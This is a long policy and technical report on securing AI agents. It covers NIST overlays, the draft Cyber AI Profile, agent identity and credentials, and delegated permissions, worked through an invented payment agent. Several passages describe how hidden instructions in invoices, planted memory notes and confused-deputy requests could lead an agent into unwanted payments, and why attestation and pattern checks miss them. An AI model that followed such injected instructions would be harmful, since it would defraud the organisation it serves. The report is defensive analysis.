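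NIST staff start with a use case, such as a company that screens job applications with AI. They list the attacks that could affect it, using the agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and match the attacks with controls. They assume the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline, and mark the selected controls it should already have as a result. They then tailor the controls to the use case and look for risks that no existing control covers. NIST has invited suggestions for new controls, so an overlay can go beyond the catalogue.

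An overlay for agents could make IA-09 specific enough for a company to implement and test. The requirement has a blank for the services and applications that need authentication. As an invented example, NIST could fill it with "every agent and sub-agent that can call a payment tool" and add that a sub-agent must not use its parent's certificate. An assessor could then start a sub-agent, have it present the parent's certificate, and check whether the payment tool rejects it.

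NIST does not require anyone to use its overlays. But federal agencies have to tailor their baselines anyway, so many would probably use a finished overlay to save themselves the work.

### The overlay project since August 2025

NIST announced the project on August 14, 2025, in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. NIST proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers of AI systems. It hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

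On January 8, 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop. The outline covers only predictive AI. In it, NIST planned a series of five reports, with agents last, and set a new target of April to June 2026 for public drafts of the first two. It expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. As of the meeting on May 5, 2026, staff were still drafting the first two reports.

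On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". On December 2, 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST has not published an agent overlay or a full public draft of any other overlay.

| Planned report | Subject | Listed by December 2, 2026 |
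|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Nothing |
| NISTIR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Nothing |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using agents, single and multiple | Nothing |

The outline gives some idea of what an agent overlay might look like. Its two use cases are a system that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job candidates. NIST worked out 11 controls as examples and named 48 more as candidates. It mentions AI agents under least privilege, noting that the principle applies to "non-human identities" as well as people.

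None of the 59 controls comes from the Identification and Authentication family. That makes some sense for a system that only produces predictions, since the moderate baseline already covers staff logins. The omission would not work for the payment agent, because its main identity control, IA-09, is outside that baseline. An agent overlay will therefore need controls that the predictive overlay does not include.

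None of the 11 worked examples changes the wording of a requirement. Ten only add to the discussion, and the other also fills in a blank that specifies when to scan for vulnerabilities. If NIST handled agents in the same way, organisations would get better explanations of their existing duties but few new duties. This may change, because the outline is an early sample and NIST has explicitly left room for changes to requirements.

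One of the examples would also be a poor model for agents. Under a control for detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests that software check incoming data for system commands, much as it identifies SQL injection, an older attack in which criminals enter database commands into a web form. Such a check can look for the fixed vocabulary of a command language, but the hidden instruction in an invoice is written in ordinary English and may not contain any of that vocabulary.

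NIST has made more progress on describing the attacks. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new attack taxonomy that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. The draft is open for public comment until December 18. NIST builds its overlays by matching attacks with controls, so the agent overlay could start from the taxonomy's list of attacks.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile and its three options

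NIST is also adapting the CSF to AI through a "community profile", its term for a version of the CSF that serves organisations with shared interests. It has already made such profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8596, or the Cyber AI Profile) on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. The draft gives advice on each of the CSF's outcomes for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

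The draft has no section on agents and mostly treats them as one kind of AI system among others. For PR.AA-01, the outcome on identities and credentials, it advises that AI systems may need their own credentials and that organisations should be able to trace actions to the system that took them. This is sound for the invented company, but it leaves out most of what makes the payment agent different from a program that sorts emails.

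NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Many included requests for more on agents, and staff concluded that the profile needed revision. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), a paper for the May 5 meeting, sets out three options. Option 1 would add a separate section on agents. Option 2 would add advice on agents to every outcome in the profile. Option 3, which NIST prefers, would add this advice only to outcomes where agents raise the most important or distinctive problems, and would mix it with the advice on other kinds of AI.

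NIST favours option 3 because readers liked the draft's structure and because some outcomes hardly change when an organisation uses agents. It thinks a separate section on agents would be harder to apply alongside the rest of the document, and that adding agents everywhere would give them too much weight. The worry about a separate section is reasonable, because a company that reads only that section could easily miss the general advice on backups or suppliers.

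But option 3 can also lose useful detail. Under option 2, NIST's sample text for PR.AA-01 tells organisations to store an agent's secrets in approved vaults and not in code, prompts or configuration files, because the model reads any password in its prompt and might repeat it. The option 3 sample leaves this advice out, although it calls for tightly limited access to data, models and tools. NIST lists the protection of secrets as a possible topic elsewhere in the essay, so the advice may return in another part of the profile.

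The essay's list of possible topics goes well beyond the draft. NIST suggests transaction limits, which could include the daily cap that the payment agent lacks. It also suggests an inventory of every tool an agent can use, a way to disable an agent's identity quickly, and a check of the agent's behaviour before it resumes work after an incident. For prompt injection, it proposes that organisations treat all external content as untrusted and add a check before every sensitive action. If the final profile includes these topics, they will fill several of the gaps in the five controls above. They would still be advice on outcomes, and an assessor would need something more exact to test.

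NIST planned to release a full public draft in 2026. In mid-November its project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. The final version may matter more to private companies than its voluntary status suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

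### Extend the frameworks, or add new requirements?

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents and received over 500 responses, which NIST will use in writing the agent overlay. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May as NIST AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that agents pose novel security threats and that the basic principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adaptation. That leaves plenty of room for dispute about how much adaptation is needed, which could range from an extra paragraph on least privilege to a new set of compulsory tests.

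The most common position is that NIST should extend its existing guidance. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, summarised the filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), which attributes this view to Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups and research centres. These respondents want NIST to add overlays and profiles for agents to SP 800-53, the CSF and related documents rather than create a parallel framework.

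The best argument for this is that most of an agent is ordinary software. If the contract store has an unpatched flaw or the mailbox has a weak password, the invented company is at risk however well it controls the model. A separate framework for agents would have to repeat the controls for those parts or leave them to the existing framework. Companies would face two audits of the same system, and the two sets of rules could become inconsistent. *Agent Security RFI*, a response by the Washington think tank CNAS, supports part of this argument. It describes secure inputs, monitoring and access control as long-standing concerns, but also says that agents bring distinct new problems.

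Industry groups add that detailed rules could do harm. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making them meaningfully safer. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern has some basis, because a NIST requirement written around one way of building agents could be out of date a year later. Wallsten and Oh Lam also cite a warning from ACT, an association of app developers, that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms.

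Extending existing frameworks has not been quick so far, though its supporters might expect it to be quicker than starting again. More than 15 months after the overlay project began, an agency that wants to deploy an AI agent still has no overlay to follow.

Some respondents, by contrast, want NIST to recognise agents as a distinct class of actor. Okta, which sells identity software, calls for "first-class digital identities", and the telecoms company Ericsson describes agents as "new insiders". These respondents argue that each existing category covers only half of the problem. If the invented company registers its agent as a service, the agent gets a certificate but no manager who answers for its decisions. If the company registers it as a user, it gets a manager but also falls under rules on training and personnel screening that make no sense for software. With a separate category, NIST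 could require every agent to have a named owner, a defined scope of authority and a way to withdraw that authority within seconds.

This is a good case for those three requirements, but it doesn't show that they need a new category. "Non-person entity" already covers agents, and NIST could attach the same requirements to agents through an overlay. The label matters less than whether an assessor can check for the owner, the scope and the withdrawal.

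Other respondents want new engineering requirements. In *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) argue that federal frameworks assume software only carries out predefined instructions. They find gaps in SP 800-53's controls on access, identity, audit and supply chains. They also point out that SP 800-218A, NIST's guide to developing generative AI securely, covers the model but not how an organisation deploys or operates an agent.

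Siskind and colleagues propose starting from the outcomes an organisation cannot accept and working backwards, a method Idaho National Laboratory developed. In the invented company, one such outcome is the loss of $980,000 through many small payments. The company could give the agent a separate bank account that never holds more than $20,000 and that the agent cannot refill. An attacker might still mislead the model, but couldn't take more than the account holds. This is the strongest argument for new requirements, because the protection does not depend on predicting what the model will do. Siskind and colleagues acknowledge that the method works for clearly defined scenarios and also needs monitoring and human oversight.

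Their evidence is weaker than their method. They state that most failures of agents are "authority failures", in which an organisation allowed the agent something it should not have, but they give no count of failures. Their one useful figure comes from the security firm Koi, which found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in an online marketplace for agents, or nearly 8%. But criminals have long planted malicious code in software marketplaces, and SP 800-53 already has a family of supply chain controls, so the figure supports extending existing controls at least as well as it supports adding new requirements.

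Two other responses concern risks that remain after an organisation has set its permissions correctly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agrees in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings. But it argues that the model and the software around it bring risks those controls were not designed for, and it wants to combine fixed rules with defences that can reason about what the agent is doing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* treats oversight during operation as a separate technical layer. One of its ideas is a risk budget, which limits an agent's total exposure over a long task. The payment agent, for example, could have to stop after paying out a certain sum or paying a certain number of new suppliers,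 even if each payment was within the rules.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions of a security incident in FISMA and in NIST's guide to incident response do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the payment agent misreads a contract and pays a supplier twice, nobody has broken in or exceeded their permissions. The company might reasonably record the second payment as an accounting error, and a pattern of such errors across many companies could go unnoticed.

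Few of these respondents want to replace the frameworks. Siskind and colleagues, who list the most gaps, still call the existing US system the necessary starting point. They ask NIST to speed up the overlays, put those for agents first, and issue interim guidance for agencies that cannot wait. The main disagreement is over how much an extension should change, and it is clearest on testing. In its meeting slides, NIST presents reuse of the existing assessment guide, SP 800-53A, as an advantage of the overlays. Siskind and colleagues want new procedures for agents added to that guide, including tests for prompt injection, and want testing repeated after every significant update to the model.

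The critics are probably right on this point. The existing procedures are good enough for the certificate, the file permissions and the $5,000 limit, so NIST can reuse most of the guide. But they don't specify how often an assessor should submit a malicious invoice, or what failure rate is acceptable for an agent that handles payments. An overlay that only adds to the discussion of existing controls would leave both questions to each assessor. CAISI already tests how easily attackers can hijack agents, so NIST has some of the expertise to answer these questions.

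NIST's decisions on agent identity could also affect competition. Several of the companies and groups that want a new kind of identity for agents are promoting their own systems. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that any design NIST chose would become the default and could give the firm behind it a lasting advantage. NIST could reduce that risk by specifying what an agent's identity has to prove and letting buyers choose the product.

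## How should an AI agent be identified and given credentials?

An agent should have its own identity, a named owner, and credentials that expire within minutes or hours. NIST staff and the six agencies behind the joint guidance largely agree on this, and organisations can build most of it from standards they already use for ordinary software. It is less clear what the identity should belong to, and agents that deal with other companies have no settled way to identify themselves.

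### The shortcuts in use today

Giving an agent somebody's password is the quickest way to connect it to a company's systems, but Fisher and Galluzzo call this a bad idea in all contexts in their NIST post of August 27, 2026, because it breaks the link between an action and whoever took it. If a clerk at the invented company lends the payment agent a login and a false payment goes out, the clerk can blame the agent, even if the clerk deliberately sent the money to a friend. The company has lost non-repudiation, a record strong enough that nobody can credibly deny their own action.

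An agent can also ask its user for a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. An agent might use it to ask which of two contracts applies, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent could also use it to obtain a login. The MCP specification advises against using elicitation for sensitive information, but developers can ignore that advice.

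Long-lived keys cause a different problem. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service. Anyone who has the string can use the service, so the log shows that somebody used the key but not who. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. If the payment agent's key is valid for three years, a contractor who copied it in the first week can still use it long after leaving. If five agents share the key, the company can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other four.

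Some people run an agent on their own computer under their own user account. The agent can then open everything its user can, and the computer records its commands as the user's. A company rule against sharing passwords may not seem to apply, because nobody has to hand one over, and the IT department may not know that the agent exists. Fisher and Galluzzo expect local agents to persist, partly because many developers prefer to work that way, and suggest confining them to a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

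Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and conversations with people in the field, and give no figures for how common password sharing and local accounts are. A reader commenting for the identity company Atsign thinks that people chose these shortcuts because they were the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance will not change this unless the safe method is also the easy one. Atsign sells such a method, but Fisher and Galluzzo make the same point about consumers.

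### From registration to proof of possession

The recommended alternative begins with registering the agent before it runs. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a letter to NIST from a company that builds digital identity software, proposes recording the organisation that owns the agent, the hardware and software it runs on, what it may do, and a chain of authority back to a legally responsible person or organisation. The invented company's entry might list the accounts manager as the agent's owner and the payments server as the machine it runs on.

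The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to compare the agent registry regularly with the agents that are running. They tie each entry to an authorised role and leave each organisation to set out in its policies who is accountable for the agent. Including the owner's name in the registry seems better, because whoever discovers a misbehaving agent will look there first. The organisation also needs a rule for what happens to the agent when its owner leaves.

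Next, the agent needs a credential that others can check. An X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, contains a name, a public key, an expiry date and the signature of the authority that issued it. It shows that the authority linked this name to this key. A certificate is not secret, so anyone can copy one. The agent must also prove that it has the matching private key, which is called proof of possession. It does this by signing fresh data, and the other side checks the signature with the public key.

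The six agencies recommend mutual TLS for every connection between agents and services. With mutual TLS, both sides prove their identity in this way, whereas on an ordinary website only the site does. The payment agent must verify that it has reached the real contract store, because a fake one could supply a forged contract to match a forged invoice.

The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", which overstates what it does. Mutual TLS lets the contract store verify that it is talking to the payment agent during a connection. But after the opening exchange, both sides protect their messages with shared keys, so either could have produced the recorded traffic. To convince an outside auditor that the agent sent the payment orders, the company would need the agent's signature on each one. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies do recommend signing authorised commands.

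A program seems to need one secret to obtain a certificate, and keeping that secret as a password in a configuration file would bring back the original problem. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE puts a small helper program on each machine. When the payment agent requests a credential, the helper looks up details about it from the operating system, for example which account is running it and which software package it came from, and compares them with the registered description. A SPIFFE credential therefore shows that a program matching that description was running on a recognised machine when SPIRE issued the credential.

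Many services use signed tokens alongside or instead of certificates. The usual format is the JSON Web Token, which *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes as a set of claims that can be signed or encrypted. The claims might be that the holder is the payment agent, that the token is for the payment tool, and that it expires at 9:09. The signature shows who issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but not that the sender is the agent it was issued to. A thief who finds the token in a log can therefore use it until it expires.

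Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) closes most of that gap. The issuer ties the token to a key that the agent holds. With each request, the agent signs a small extra message that contains the time, the type of request and the address of the service. A thief with only the token can't sign that message. But the signature does not cover the contents of the request, such as the amount of a payment or the account it goes to.

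### One morning in the life of a credential

The payment agent starts at 9:00 with no password or key in its files. It asks SPIRE's helper for a credential. The helper checks the program against its registration, creates a key pair, and gets SPIRE's central server to sign a certificate valid for one hour.

At 9:01 the agent connects to the contract store by mutual TLS and reads a contract. At 9:04 it needs to prepare a payment, so it presents its certificate to the company's authorization server and receives a token valid for five minutes and only for the payment tool. It sends the order to the payment tool with the token and a DPoP message. The tool checks both, then checks whether this agent may make this payment.

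At 9:30 the helper replaces the certificate, well before it expires. The agent finishes its work at 9:40 and stops. Nobody has to cancel the last certificate, because it expires at 10:30. Until then, an attacker who had copied the private key from the machine's memory could still pose as the agent.

If the company discovers such a theft, it needs to revoke the credential, or cancel it before it expires. If the company removes the agent from the registry at 9:35, SPIRE issues no more certificates, but the current one has 55 minutes left. If the payment tool accepted any unexpired certificate, a thief who prepared one $4,900 payment every ten seconds could prepare 330 in that time, worth about $1.6 million. With five-minute certificates, the thief could prepare at most 30, worth $147,000.

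The agencies advise refusing any key that is not listed in the registry, so the tool could also check the registry before each payment. The theft would then stop at once, but the company could pay nobody while the registry was out of service, and the registry would become an attractive target. The check is probably worth these drawbacks for payments, but a short expiry time is enough for an agent that books meeting rooms.

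NIST has finished its guidance on tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) set out draft recommendations in December 2025, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on September 15. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that it covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidance is for federal agencies and cloud providers and deals with tokens in general. Commenting on the draft, the consultancy KPMG wrote that further guidance tailored to AI agents would follow.

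### NIST's concept paper

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed such a project on agent identity and took comments until April 2. The project would cover agents inside an organisation, such as those that help staff with everyday tasks, analyse security data or develop software. Its first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

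The concept paper consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They list standards the project might use, including SPIFFE and SPIRE, the authorization standard OAuth, and SCIM, which can create and remove an agent's accounts across many systems. They don't say which an organisation should choose.

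The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's listing for a November 10 conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE has posted a summary of the comments to a new online resource hub and now takes feedback continuously. The demonstration had apparently not begun by the time of the talk, since Galluzzo still calls it "planned" in the listing and the NCCoE's project page lists even a draft project description as a future step. On October 27, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in the series that began in August.

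Several respondents have published their letters. DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) argue in *NIST and AI agents*, a post for the password company 1Password, that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including identification, attestation, enrolment and authentication. The distinction is useful to buyers, who could easily mistake a product that solves one of these problems for a complete solution. For example, an agent may have a valid certificate that was issued to the wrong program.

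SpruceID suggests borrowing from SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, which rank the ways people log in by how much assurance they provide. An agent version might rank a key stored in an ordinary file below one protected by a special chip. *Securing AI Agents* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's summary of responses from companies and groups to CAISI's separate request on agent security, reports a consensus that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but is incomplete for agents.

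The joint guidance answers some of the questions in the concept paper. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates, and want the agent to give fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request. This rules out borrowed passwords and keys shared between agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry guide, also treats agents as "first-class identities".

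But the six agencies do not name a standard for issuing the identity or set a maximum lifetime for a credential. They accept a managed identity service, a public key infrastructure or decentralised identifiers. A company building the system would get the goal from the joint guidance and a list of possible parts from the concept paper, but would have to work out for itself how the parts fit together. The NCCoE's demonstration is supposed to fill this gap.

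The gap may also be harder to fill than the list of standards suggests. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of those standards, told NIST that users and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are "still maturing". A standard can exist for years before the products a company already owns support it.

### What does the identity belong to?

An employee's login identifies a known person, but "the payment agent" could mean at least four things, and each would lead to a different way of identifying the agent and giving it credentials.

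| Identity belongs to | Example | Changes when | Fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The LLM that the company rents | The developer releases a new version | Which customer's agent acted |
| The configuration | Invoice agent, version 14 | The company edits the instructions, tools or choice of model | Which of several running copies acted |
| The running instance | The copy that started at 9:00 | The program restarts | Which invoice it was working on |
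| The task | Checking one particular invoice | Each new invoice arrives | What the agent did on other invoices |

The model is the worst choice for identifying an agent, since thousands of other companies may rent the same one. The other three are all useful to an investigator. The joint guidance does not specify whether ten copies of the payment agent are one agent or ten. SPIFFE doesn't settle this either, since an administrator can register all ten under one name or give each its own.

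SpruceID proposes giving an agent a long-lived identity, tied to the organisation and to the agent's hardware and software, and permissions that last only for a task or session. This would work well for the payment agent. Its name and owner would stay the same for years, so auditors could follow its history, and each short-lived token could identify the running copy and the invoice by number.

The proposal does not specify when a changed agent counts as a new one. If the invented company switches to a cheaper model but keeps the agent's name, the contract store will accept the new model based on tests of the old one. Creating a new identity for every edit to the instructions would prevent that mistake, but the company might go through 14 identities in a month and leave old ones in the registry. A compromise would be to keep the name and put a version number in the credential, so that the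 payment tool can reject untested versions. None of the standards in the concept paper requires this.

Sub-agents make the problem worse. SpruceID's chain of authority suggests naming a sub-agent after its parent, so that the log shows, for example, that the payment agent created a contract reader. But other systems also have to be able to check that name. In many products, a sub-agent is only a second conversation with the model inside the same program. The operating system treats the parent and sub-agent as one process, so SPIRE's helper can't tell them apart, and either can use the other's keys. To give them identities that other systems can check separately, the company would have to run the sub-agent as a separate program, preferably in its own container.

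The registry also works poorly for sub-agents, because a short-lived one can appear and disappear between two checks of the registry against the running agents. A company could instead register a type of sub-agent in advance, limit how many the parent may create, and let SPIRE give each one its own short-lived certificate. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, lists agents that pass authority to other agents among the cases that need better solutions. How much authority a sub-agent should receive is a separate question about permissions.

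### What attestation can prove

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents use attestation to prove that they are running "expected and unmodified code". Attestation is evidence about what a machine is running. Usually, software or a special chip computes a fingerprint of a program's files, signs it, and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with the expected fingerprint. Changing even one character in the files changes the fingerprint.

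For the payment agent, this would work on the scaffolding, the tools and the written instructions. An attacker who secretly raised the $5,000 limit in the payment tool's files would change the fingerprint. The rented model is harder because it runs on the AI developer's computers. The invented company would need the developer to provide the attestation, and it has little power to insist on one.

Even a perfect attestation of every file would be little help in predicting what the agent will do, because the model's output varies. An attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice changes none of the agent's files, so the agent would pass the check while following the attacker's instruction. The company also can't compare the agent's memory with a fixed fingerprint, because the agent keeps adding notes to it. Yet a planted note that a certain supplier needs no contract check could affect every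 later run.

Attestation is still worth having because it stops an attacker from replacing the agent with a different program, which is a serious and much older kind of attack. But the agencies ask only for proof about the agent's code, so a manager who sees "attested" on a dashboard could wrongly assume that the agent is safe.

The Box Commons, a small industry body, argues in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of how safely the agent behaves. It says an agent should need a safety certificate before it may act in sensitive settings. Insurers could use the same certificates to set prices.

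This would appeal somewhat to buyers, who mostly can't test an agent themselves. But a behaviour certificate would describe past tests of one combination of model, instructions and tools, and would be out of date as soon as any of them changed. Testing methods are also still weak, as the six agencies admit. It would be safer to keep behaviour certificates separate from identity credentials. A service can verify a key with near certainty, and combining the two might lead people to trust the test results more than they should.

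### Agents that deal with other companies

Inside the invented company, one IT department controls both the payment agent and the contract store, but no common authority controls both a consumer's agent and the businesses it deals with. Suppose a customer gives a personal AI agent their password for the company's web shop and tells it to order a desk. The shop sees a normal login. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that companies may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a human.

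An online shop has to tell apart human customers, agents that customers have authorised, and malicious bots. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Better Identity Coalition told NIST that existing bot detection cannot do this because it is designed to block automation rather than recognise automation that a customer has approved. The coalition wants standards that tie an agent to the person who authorised it and let the agent log in without learning that person's main password.

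FIDO, an industry alliance that develops standards for passwordless login, is exploring ways to give agents their own login credentials, tied to a user's identity. Fisher and Galluzzo describe this work as in its early phases. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports that GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the biometrics firm iProov are also working on ways to verify agents or to obtain human approval for their actions. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the domain registrar GoDaddy has proposed an "Agent Name Service" that ties agents to internet domain names. A domain name could show the shop which company runs the agent, but not which customer asked for the desk.

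Incentives may be as much of an obstacle to identifying agents as technology. A shop can easily block an agent that identifies itself, or show it higher prices. Operators will be tempted to pass their agents off as humans unless shops offer identified agents something in return, such as fewer interruptions at checkout. Customers may also dislike an identifier that lets all shops recognise the same agent and combine what they know about its owner.

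Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official who wants digital IDs for agents, said in August 2026 that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). An agency can give its agent a good certificate today, but another agency may have no way to check it.

### Would decentralised identifiers help?

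A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder can create without asking a central authority. A document linked to the name lists the holder's public keys, and the holder proves control of the name by signing with the matching private key. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, publishes the specification. A DID usually works with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. For example, a bank might sign a statement that an agent works for a particular company.

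The best argument for DIDs is that they work between organisations. The invented company issues the payment agent's certificates itself, and its suppliers have no reason to trust them. If the agent had to log in to the websites of 300 suppliers, the company might need a separate arrangement with each. SpruceID argues that shared credential formats would let each supplier check the agent without a custom connection. A supplier could also check it without contacting the bank that issued the credential, so the bank would not learn where the agent does business.

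astral100 (2026), in *Re*, a letter to NIST about the concept paper, recommends adding DIDs to the project and points to the AT Protocol, an open protocol for social networks, as a working implementation of agent identity. That is evidence that agents can use DIDs in practice. It is weaker evidence for payments, where a stolen identity can cost far more than it would on a social network.

The main objection is that a DID proves control of a key but not who controls it. A criminal can create a thousand DIDs in a minute. The supplier therefore needs a credential from an issuer it trusts, and a way to know which issuers deserve trust. SpruceID itself calls for trust registries to do this. Somebody would have to run those registries and decide whom to admit, much as certificate authorities do now. In a comment on Fisher and Galluzzo's post, a reader from the security company Hushmesh adds that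 a firm that accepts another firm's agent also depends on the other firm's staff, infrastructure and handling of keys. A DID alone does not remove those dependencies, and Hushmesh wants a new cryptographic design to make them verifiable.

Checking a credential without contacting anyone also makes revocation slower. If a supplier downloads the list of cancelled credentials once a day, a stolen credential may keep working for almost 24 hours after it is cancelled. More frequent downloads shorten that time but give up part of the independence that made DIDs attractive. Companies that already have internet domains can also use ordinary certificates to prove to a stranger that they control the domain, as every secure website does.

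For the payment agent's work inside the company, DIDs would add complexity without solving any problem that SPIFFE and certificates don't already solve. They are easier to justify for consumer agents and for agents that deal with hundreds of organisations. SpruceID, which sells this technology, suggests that the NCCoE build both a conventional OAuth system and one based on verifiable credentials, and compare their security, scalability and running costs. That would be a fair test, but the NCCoE would first have to widen its project, because DIDs are not on the concept paper's list of standards and the external agents that need them most are outside the first phase.

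## How should an agent's permissions be limited when it acts for someone else?

An agent acting for someone else should get only the part of that person's authority needed for the task, and that authority should expire within minutes. Each service the agent contacts should be able to identify both the agent and the person it is acting for. Developers can build much of this from published standards. But a permission check only compares a request with the rules, so a payment that the rules allow will go through even if nobody wanted it.

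### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a warehouse worker at the invented company, who isn't allowed to open contracts, asks the payment agent what the company pays for packaging. The agent opens the contract and answers. The contract store checked the agent's certificate and permissions, which were valid, but had no information showing that the agent was acting for the worker.

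The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term for their procurement scenario, in which an attacker inherits an agent's broad access through a compromised tool. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to do what an ordinary user could not. Other agents trust the procurement agent's output, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity.

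The scenario mixes two kinds of attack. Inheriting an agent's access is close to taking over the agent, and short-lived credentials help against that. In a confused deputy attack, the agent still has its own code and credentials and works as designed. The agencies' other scenario, in which an insider asks a patching agent to delete the firewall logs, is a clearer example of a confused deputy attack.

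An agent should be allowed to do only what both it and the person it acts for may do. If the agent may read 400 contracts and a clerk may read 40 of them, the clerk can read only those 40 through the agent, and a warehouse worker with no access to contracts can read none. The contract store can apply this rule only if each request identifies both the agent and the person. The rule doesn't help if an attacker uses text in an invoice to make the agent do something the clerk is allowed to do.

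### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without that person's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) describes two ways for one party to act for another. With impersonation, the agent gets the user's rights within a defined context, and services cannot tell it from the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the agent and the user.

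If the payment agent impersonates a clerk, the contract store logs that the clerk opened a contract. With delegation, the store can log that the agent opened it for the clerk. The company can then tell the clerk's actions from the agent's and block the agent while the clerk keeps working.

A token can limit impersonation to one service, a few minutes or a single use, which is much safer than giving the agent a password. But the record still attributes the agent's actions to the person it impersonates.

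Developers can also end up with impersonation by accident. In a token exchange, a program trades one token for another, usually to use a different service. It must send a token for the user and may add one for the acting party. Delegation is impossible without the second token, and even with both, the authorization server may issue a new token that doesn't name both parties. A customer therefore can't tell from a vendor's claim to support token exchange whether the product uses delegation or impersonation. An assessor would have to inspect a token and check that the service reads the agent's name and doesn't treat the request as the user's own.

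### From broad scopes to one payment

OAuth tokens traditionally limit access through scopes, which are short labels for kinds of access, such as "read contracts" or "prepare payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) describes scopes as good enough for reading a user's profile but too coarse for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. The specification, usually called RAR, lets a program describe the access it requests in structured fields, such as a payment of €123.50 with the payee's name, bank account and reference.

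The authorization server must reject any request that contains a field it doesn't recognise. If a developer misspells the field for the maximum amount, the request fails, which is safer than issuing a token with no maximum.

RAR still leaves room for mistakes, because an entry covers every combination of the values it lists. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a request for "read" and "write" access to "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. If the payment agent used one entry to request "read" and "edit" access to contracts and payment orders, it would get permission to edit contracts even if it only needed to read them. To avoid this, the developer needs separate entries for contracts and payment orders.

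### A payment through four hands

Suppose a clerk is allowed to prepare payments of up to $50,000 to any approved supplier. The clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 1187, which is for $3,200 from Northfield Paper.

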